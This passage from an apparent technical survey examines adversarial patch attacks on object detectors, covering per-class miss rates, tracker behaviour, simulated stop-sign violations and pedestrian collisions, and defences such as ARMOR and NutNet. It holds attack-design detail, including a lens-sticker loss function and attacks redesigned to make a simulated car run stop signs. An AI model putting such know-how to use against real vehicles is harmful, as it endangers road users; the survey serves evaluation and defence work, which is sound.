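An attack's success can depend on an object's size in the photograph as well as the share of it that is covered, and classes differ in how large they usually appear. Suppose an attack hides 60% of small objects and 10% of large ones, whatever their class. If 80% of the pedestrians and 20% of the cars in a test set are small, the attack hides 50% of the pedestrians and 20% of the cars, so pedestrians look more vulnerable even though class has no effect.

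An evaluator can check for this by comparing classes within narrow ranges of box size, patch coverage and clean confidence. Clean confidence matters because a class that starts closer to the threshold needs a smaller drop to be missed.

REAP partly accounts for differences in confidence between detectors and classes. According to its appendix, it sets a separate threshold for each detector and class to maximise F1 on clean images, so a class with low scores gets a lower threshold. But the benchmark does not report the scores, so readers cannot tell whether small diamond signs lost more confidence than large ones or just started with less.

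The overlap criterion also complicates comparison, because the same shift in pixels lowers the IoU more for small objects. *Correctness Metric Matters* argues that IoU fails entirely as a test of correctness for tiny people filmed from drones.

### Hiding one class and sparing the others

Attackers may want a difference between classes. Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues (2021), in *The Translucent Patch*, designed a see-through sticker for a camera lens that hides stop signs while the detector continues to find everything else. The sticker affects the whole image, so the researchers had to limit the damage explicitly. Their loss combines four terms:

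loss = 0.74 × stop-sign score + 0.15 × IoU of the stop-sign box + 0.10 × change in other classes' scores + 0.01 × printing error

The stop-sign score is objectness multiplied by class probability. The third term is the average absolute change in confidence for the other classes, so this attack tries to lower confidence for stop signs but penalizes drops for other objects.

In the physical test, the researchers filmed driving videos on a screen through the printed sticker and ran YOLOv5 with a threshold of 0.4. They also tested a sticker with random spots:

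| Sticker | Stop signs missed | Other objects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised | 42.27% | 21.54% |
| Random | 20.57% | 19.27% |
| Difference | 21.70 points | 2.27 points |

Compared with the control, optimising the spots on the lens raised the miss rate by almost ten times as many percentage points for stop signs as for other objects. The raw figures suggest that the attack hid stop signs only twice as often as other objects. The control also shows that about half of the missed stop signs could be due to the presence of spots, whether or not they were optimised.

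Digital tests were less favourable to the attacker because the sticker lowered AP for the other classes to 82.69%, about ten points lower than with the random sticker. Adding more spots lowered AP for the other classes as well as for stop signs. With five spots, AP was 77.45% for stop signs and 91.72% for the other classes, and with fifteen it was 47.9% and 72.49%.

People labelled the stop signs, but YOLOv5 itself labelled the objects in the "other" column, so its clean AP for them is 100% by definition. That column also leaves out any object that YOLOv5 misses on clean images. It pools seven classes, from cars to fire hydrants, and if cars are the most common, the sticker could hide most of the fire hydrants without changing the total much.

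The sticker transferred to other detectors, lowering stop-sign AP by 42 points on YOLOv5, 40 on Faster R-CNN and 24 on YOLOv2. YOLOv2's AP started lower, at 81.54% instead of about 95%, and ended at 57.36%, slightly above the other two.

### What an average over classes hides

REAP's average ASR of 39.2% for Faster R-CNN gives each of the 11 sign types equal weight. Weighting each type by its number of signs gives about 32%, because circles make up 54% of the signs. Neither average shows that the attack hides one sign type 89.1% of the time.

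Small diamonds are only 2% of the signs. If a defence protected all of them and changed nothing else, the average weighted by signs would fall by two percentage points and the average over types by eight. The headline figure may therefore barely change when a defence protects a rare class, even if that class matters a great deal to road safety.

A pooled confidence drop has the same weakness. Suppose a test set contains 900 cars and 100 cyclists, and the threshold is 0.50:

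| | Cars | Cyclists | All objects pooled | Mean of the two classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean score | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.875 | 0.775 |
| Attacked score | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Confidence drop | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.065 | 0.125 |
| Missed | 0% | 100% | 10% | 50% |

A pooled drop of 0.065 and a pooled miss rate of 10% make the attack look weak, even though the detector now misses every cyclist. Averaging the per-class results makes the problem easier to notice but does not show which class is affected. It also gives small classes more influence than their data may justify. In REAP, only 133 signs were pentagons, and YOLOF's failure rate on them ranged from 41.4% to 84.3%, depending on the attack algorithm and optimiser.

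### What a comparable results table must state

The rows of a comparable table should give one class on one detector, with results for the clean image, the control patch and the attack side by side. This invented example has the minimum:

| Detector and threshold | Class | Objects | Median share covered | Mean score: clean / gray / attacked | Missed: clean / gray / attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
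| A, 0.50 | Car | 900 | 8% | 0.90 / 0.88 / 0.80 | 2% / 3% / 6% |
| A, 0.50 | Cyclist | 100 | 15% | 0.70 / 0.62 / 0.41 | 9% / 18% / 64% |
| B, 0.30 | Car | 900 | 8% | 0.52 / 0.50 / 0.41 | 2% / 3% / 9% |
| B, 0.30 | Cyclist | 100 | 15% | 0.44 / 0.40 / 0.26 | 10% / 17% / 66% |

Confidence for cyclists fell by 0.29 in detector A and 0.18 in detector B, but the two detectors missed almost the same share of them. All the miss rates use every labelled object as the denominator, so readers can calculate conditional or net rates if the evaluator also publishes results for each object.

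The text around the table needs to supply the rest:

- **The score.** Whether it is a class probability, a product with objectness or a similarity to a text prompt, and the exact prompt if there is one.
- **The threshold.** How the evaluator chose it, on which images, and how many false alarms per clean image it allows. An ASR-threshold curve for each class shows whether the misses are narrow.
- **Matching.** The IoU criterion, the duplicate-removal settings, the minimum score for keeping a box, and the score given to an object with no box.
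- **The patch.** Its size relative to the object, the detector and class used to optimise it, and whether the test was digital or printed.
- **The kind of failure.** Separate counts of missing boxes, wrong labels and misplaced boxes.
- **Uncertainty.** The number of independently optimised patches as well as the number of objects. A thousand images with one patch show how well that patch works, but not how much the result would change if the attacker ran the optimisation again.

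## What lower confidence does to the system that uses the detector

A detector's output usually goes to other software. An automatic checkout turns it into a bill, and a self-driving car tracks the detected objects and plans its path before it brakes. Depending on that software, lower confidence can matter even when the detector still reports the object, and a miss can sometimes have no effect.

### Systems that act on single frames

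The simplest system applies one confidence threshold to the detections in each frame and acts on the result. At a threshold of 0.50, it treats a pedestrian scored at 0.60 the same as one scored at 0.90. Its behaviour changes only if the detector misses the pedestrian, though a miss in a single frame is enough.

When a system uses two confidence thresholds, a drop too small to cause a miss can still change how the system responds. If a robot slows down for any pedestrian scored above 0.30 and stops for any scored above 0.70, a drop from 0.90 to 0.60 makes the robot slow down instead of stopping. An evaluator using a threshold of 0.50 would record no miss.

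*Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* examines cameras that identify products in shops without staff. Besides the share of products that disappear, it measures an attack's practical impact by what happens to the boxes. For attacks that hide products, the measure is:

box loss = 1 − overlap between the original box and the box under attack

The overlap is complete IoU, a version of IoU that also reflects the boxes' shapes and the distance between their centres. The researchers argue that software looking for anomalies would probably notice a box far too small for its product. In digital tests on snacks, the two measures gave different pictures:

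| Detector | Patch | Products that disappeared | Box loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | Random noise | 33.6% | 0.272 |
| YOLOv5 | Optimised, from a gray start | 91.1% | 0.906 |
| Faster R-CNN | Random noise | 65.7% | 0.291 |
| Faster R-CNN | Optimised, from a random start | 81.5% | 0.435 |

Faster R-CNN failed on most of the snacks but lost less than half of the box overlap, so it probably still drew a box around many products it no longer identified correctly. A checkout could flag these products for a person to check, but it could not flag a product with no box.

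The researchers also put printed patches on products on a real shelf and recorded 150 consecutive frames for each test. The patches hid snacks from the detector in 69.1% of frames and fruit in 77.6%. With printed noise, the detector failed in only four frames for one snack and two for one fruit, so covering the product explains little of the effect.

These disappearance rates count frames, so they don't show how often a checkout's bill would be wrong, and neither does the box loss. If a patch hides a snack in 69.1% of 150 frames, the detector still finds it in about 46. A checkout that bills from a single frame would probably miss the snack, while one that charges for anything detected in at least ten frames would not. The average may also combine products that were almost always hidden with others that were usually visible.

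### Tracking an object through a gap

A tracker links detections of the same object across frames. Many trackers use a Kalman filter to predict an object's next position from its past motion, then match new boxes to the predictions. To limit the effect of isolated errors, a tracker may start a track only after several consecutive detections and delete it only after several consecutive misses.

*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) gives the tracking settings of two driving systems. Baidu's Apollo starts a track after four frames and deletes it after six missed frames, while Autoware.AI starts one after three and deletes it after five. At 20 frames per second, six frames last 0.3 seconds, during which a car at 35 mph (56 km/h) travels less than 5 metres.

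Trackers traditionally discard low-scoring boxes before matching. *ByteTrack* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) instead matches in two rounds. It first matches boxes that score above a threshold, 0.6 by default, to existing tracks. It then tries to match the remaining tracks to the low-scoring boxes, based on how much the boxes overlap the tracks' predicted positions. It discards low-scoring boxes that match no track, and only high-scoring boxes can start a new track.

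In one published example, a person walks behind someone else and the detector's confidence score for that person falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and then to 0.1. A tracker that discards boxes scoring below 0.5 loses the person, but a tracker that matches low-scoring boxes in a second round does not.

The table compares the systems for one pedestrian, assuming a threshold of 0.50 and Apollo's settings for starting and deleting tracks:

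| Pedestrian's score | Single-frame system | Ordinary tracker | Tracker that also uses low scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls from 0.90 to 0.60 | Detects | Keeps the track | Keeps the track |
| Falls to 0.30 for three frames | Misses for three frames | Keeps the track | Keeps the track |
| Falls to 0.30 permanently | Misses | Deletes the track after six frames | Keeps the track while the boxes fit |
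| Falls so low that no box remains | Misses | Deletes the track after six frames | Deletes the track after six frames |
| Is 0.30 from the first frame | Misses | Never starts a track | Never starts a track |

A score of 0.30 can therefore be harmless for an object that already has a track, but it can prevent a new track from starting. This limits the protection that tracking gives against printed patches, because a person wearing one may have a low score from the moment they come into view.

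A tracker can also keep a track in memory without reporting it. The *ByteTrack* software keeps a lost track for 30 frames but does not output a box for it. If the object reappears in that time, it gets its old identity back, but until then a planner that reads only the output would have no object to brake for.

Zhang and colleagues compared their method with SORT, a simple tracker that uses only high-scoring boxes, on pedestrian videos from the MOT17 dataset. Their method raised tracking accuracy, which combines misses, false positives and identity switches, from 74.6 to 76.6 and reduced identity switches from 291 to 159. *ByteTrackV2* (2023) reports that the method was also less sensitive than SORT to the choice of threshold between 0.2 and 0.8.

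The low scores in these tests came from people blocking one another and from motion blur, not from attacks. An attack that also moves the box could keep the box from matching the predicted position.

An attack that only hides an object has to keep hiding it until the tracker deletes its track. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (2019) considers a tracker that deletes a track after 60 misses at 30 frames per second, and concludes that the attack would need to succeed in more than 98.3% of frames, or 59 out of 60. Even that might not be enough, because if frames were independent, a 98.3% success rate would produce 60 misses in a given run of 60 frames only 36% of the time.

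Real misses cluster in consecutive frames, which helps the attacker. The 69-frame run of misses that Cao and colleagues recorded would be long enough to make this tracker drop the object, but the runs for the earlier patches they tested would not.

Misplaced boxes can affect a tracker after far fewer frames than missed detections. The 2019 paper also tested an attack that distorts the tracker's prediction of where an object will go, which required altering the detector's output for only two to three consecutive frames on average. A tracker that ignores a short gap in detections can still follow a misplaced box.

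### When detector misses change how a car drives

Wang and colleagues tested whether attacks that hide stop signs make a car run them. They printed full-size signs, filmed them from a road at distances of 4 to 45 metres, and measured how often each detector missed them in nine distance ranges. They then simulated a car with a tracker, a planner and brakes, and randomly removed its stop-sign detections at those rates.

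Five combinations of attack and detector had average miss rates of 5.2% to 71.2%. None made the car cross the stop line in ten runs each at 25, 30 and 35 mph. If the 30 runs for each combination were independent, zero violations would be compatible with a true violation rate of up to 9.5%.

The researchers attribute this to the fact that the system was already tracking the sign when the car needed to brake. At 30 mph, the car needs about 15 metres to stop. One attack on YOLOv3 had an average miss rate of 53.1%, but the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames at 15 to 20 metres.

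The highest miss rate, 71.2%, also overstates the attack's effect. It comes from the sticker attack of Eykholt and colleagues on YOLOv2, which could not detect even a clean sign beyond 20 metres. Averaged over the same nine ranges, YOLOv2 missed the clean sign 66.4% of the time, so the attack added 4.8 percentage points. Between 10 and 20 metres, YOLOv2 detected the attacked sign slightly more often than the clean one.

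Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to work at the distances where a miss could affect braking. FTE in the table is an earlier stop-sign attack:

| Attack and detector | Speed | Average miss rate, original / redesigned | Stop-sign violations, original / redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues, YOLOv2 | 25 mph | 71.2% / 87.8% | 0% / 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 30 mph | 53.3% / 70.4% | 0% / 100% |
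| FTE, YOLOv5 | 30 mph | 41.0% / 62.3% | 0% / 80% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 35 mph | 41.0% / 62.3% | 0% / 100% |

The average miss rate can be a poor indicator of an attack's effect on driving. An intermediate version of the attack on YOLOv2 raised the average by only three points, from 71.2% to 74.2%, but violations at 25 mph rose from 0% to 90%. The miss rate rose from 65.4% to 99.3% at 15 to 20 metres and fell from 41.8% to 4.4% at 4 to 5 metres, where the car could no longer stop in time anyway.

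The result for the original attacks also depends on how hard the car brakes. At 35 mph, the original FTE attack on YOLOv5 caused no violations when the car could brake at 6.0 m/s². When it braked at 3.4 m/s², the attack caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware's. Stopping takes about 20 metres at the higher rate and 36 metres at the lower one. The attack hid the sign in only 12% of frames at 20 to 25 metres but in at least 96% beyond 30 metres, so a car that brakes more gently has to detect the sign at distances where the attack nearly always hides it.

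Pedestrians were more vulnerable than stop signs. When the car used YOLOv2, it hit pedestrians wearing an earlier T-shirt pattern, used without any redesign, in 20% of runs at 25 mph and in every run at 30 and 35 mph. With YOLOv5, the rates at those speeds were 0%, 10% and 60%. No collision rates were reported for pedestrians without the pattern, so these results do not show how many collisions the pattern caused.

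The simulation probably overstates how long tracks last, because it removes detections independently in each frame. At a 60% miss rate, the chance of missing an object in six given consecutive frames is less than 5% if misses are independent, but could approach 60% if they come in long runs. The simulation also either keeps a detection or removes it entirely, so it cannot show whether a tracker could have used the low-scoring boxes.

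### Combining a camera with another sensor

The simulated car relied on a camera alone. If a car also has radar, it can combine the two, and then the size of a confidence drop can matter even without a miss. Suppose both sensors give calibrated probabilities, their errors are independent, and a pedestrian was equally likely to be present or absent beforehand. The combined odds are then:

combined odds = camera odds × radar odds

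The odds of a probability p are p / (1 − p). The table gives the combined probability for a weak and a strong radar signal:

| Camera score | With radar at 0.40 | With radar at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.89 |

If the car brakes when the combined probability from camera and radar exceeds 0.70, lowering the camera's score for a pedestrian from 0.90 to 0.60 prevents braking when the radar signal is weak. The camera would still report the pedestrian at a threshold of 0.50. When the radar signal is strong, the car brakes even if the camera score falls to 0.30.

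Real detectors seldom meet these assumptions. An overconfident camera would have too much influence on the result, much as the most confident detector dominated the combinations that Oksuz and colleagues tested. Bad weather can weaken both sensors at once, and the calculation would then overstate the second sensor's protection.

### Lowering the threshold as a defence

The simplest defence against a confidence drop is to lower the detection threshold. How well this works depends on how far the attack pushes scores below the current threshold.

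Suppose 200 pedestrians wear patches in a set of 1,000 images, and an operator considers lowering the threshold from 0.50 to 0.25. A shallow attack leaves 40 pedestrians above 0.50 and 120 between 0.25 and 0.50. A deep attack also leaves 40 above 0.50, but only 10 in the lower range. The detector raises 30 false alarms at 0.50 and 230 at 0.25.

The operator could instead accept the lower scores only where a tracker already expects a pedestrian. Suppose this condition admits 100 of the 120 pedestrians in the shallow case, 8 of the 10 in the deep case, and 20 of the 200 extra false alarms:

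| | Threshold 0.50 | Threshold 0.25 | 0.25 only for existing tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected under the shallow attack | 40 | 160 | 140 |
| Detected under the deep attack | 40 | 50 | 48 |
| False alarms | 30 | 230 | 50 |

Lowering the threshold everywhere adds fewer than two false alarms for each pedestrian recovered from the shallow attack, but 20 for each one recovered from the deep attack. In tests by Liang and colleagues, confidence drops were mostly shallow in Grounding DINO Base and mostly deep in YOLO11s.

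Patches are much rarer in ordinary use than in this test set, but false alarms occur with or without an attack. If the same 200 patched pedestrians were spread over 100,000 images, lowering the threshold would add 20,000 false alarms, or 167 for each pedestrian recovered from the shallow attack. It would also recover some pedestrians without patches, which is probably a better reason for most operators to lower it.

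*A Hybrid Approach To Real-Time Multi-Object Tracking* (2023) describes the same trade-off for ordinary tracking and also matches low-scoring boxes only to existing tracks. Zhang and colleagues found that this restriction filters out false positives well. In some of their videos, false positives far outnumbered real people among the low-scoring boxes, but real people were a clear majority of the low-scoring boxes the tracker accepted.

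An attacker who expects the detection threshold to be lowered can design a patch that reduces confidence further. Lowering the threshold may therefore fail against future patches, even if it recovers objects whose confidence current patches push only slightly below the threshold.

### Whether defences that restore confidence also prevent misses

*ARMOR* changes the detector's training rather than its threshold. It blacks out everything outside the labelled cars in the training images and places random patches on the cars. It also mixes in the original images so that the detector does not learn to treat every area that isn't black as a car.

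The researchers optimised a patch against the defended detector itself and measured confidence and AP as they added each part of the training:

| Training | Mean confidence, clean | Mean confidence, attacked | AP, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with simulated weather | 0.96 | 0.14 | 0.95 |
| With random patches added | 0.96 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| With blacked-out backgrounds added | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
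| With original images mixed back in (full *ARMOR*) | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.97 |

Reporting only AP or only average confidence would be misleading. Ordinary fine-tuning kept AP at 0.95, although average confidence was far below a threshold of 0.50. Blacking out backgrounds restored most of the confidence, but AP fell to 0.30 because the detector produced many false positives.

The researchers do not report a miss rate, but the mean and standard deviation set limits on it. Cantelli's inequality holds for any distribution. If the standard deviation is σ, then:

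share of scores at least k above the mean ≤ σ² / (σ² + k²)

The same limit applies to scores at least k below the mean. After ordinary fine-tuning, attacked cars had a mean score of 0.14 and a standard deviation of 0.14, so at most 13% could score 0.50 or higher, and the detector must have missed at least 87% at that threshold. With *ARMOR*, the mean was 0.62 and the standard deviation 0.20, so the detector could have missed at most 74% because of low confidence. Higher confidence therefore meant fewer misses in this test, as long as the boxes were well placed. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, the detector with *ARMOR* would have missed about 27%.

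The evidence from printed patches is less conclusive. Mean confidence was 0.38 for the fine-tuned detector and 0.75 for *ARMOR*, but the scores varied so much that the possible ranges for the miss rate overlap. The miss rate was at least 10% without *ARMOR* and at most 46% with it. If the scores were normally distributed, the rates would be about 63% and 14%, so *ARMOR* probably reduced misses, but this is not certain.

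*ARMOR* may also cause misses when there is no attack. In a test with fast-moving toy cars blurred by motion, mean confidence on clean cars was 0.95 for the fine-tuned detector and 0.65 for *ARMOR*. If the scores were normally distributed, the reported standard deviation of 0.27 would put about 29% of the clean cars below 0.50 with *ARMOR*, and almost none without it. The defence is also weaker against other versions of the attack, and the strongest version tested reduced its mean confidence to 0.48.

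*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* uses AP and attack success rate instead of average confidence. The benchmark tests 11 defences with 94 patches and 11 detectors. Most of the defences find the patch and cover it before the detector sees the image. The table gives average AP for people, with the clean results from the benchmark's supplement:

| Defence | AP, attacked | Lowest attacked AP | AP, clean |
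|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.74 | – | 92.70 |
| NutNet | 76.53 | 55.79 | 89.41 |
| PAD | 76.12 | 40.99 | 91.41 |
| NAPGuard | 75.94 | 46.93 | 92.68 |

NutNet, the best defence by AP, also had the lowest attack success rate. The benchmark does not report confidence, so readers cannot tell whether the recovered people had high scores or only just passed the threshold. NAPGuard located patches most accurately but did not have the lowest attack success rate, so the researchers advise against judging a defence by how well it finds patches.

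NutNet's AP is 0.59 points higher than NAPGuard's on attacked images but 3.27 points lower on clean ones, so the clean results could change which defence to choose. If AP could be averaged over the two kinds of image, NutNet would be the better choice only when more than about 85% of images contained a patch. AP doesn't combine exactly like this, but the gap is large enough to favour NAPGuard where attacks are rare, unless the attacker designs a patch to defeat it. The researchers found that such adaptive attacks substantially bypass many defences, although PAD remained relatively robust.

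PAD takes about 30 seconds per image, far too long for a car that must brake within a second or two. In tests with printed patches, it also tended to mistake people for patches and remove them from the image, so the defence could make the detector miss a person.
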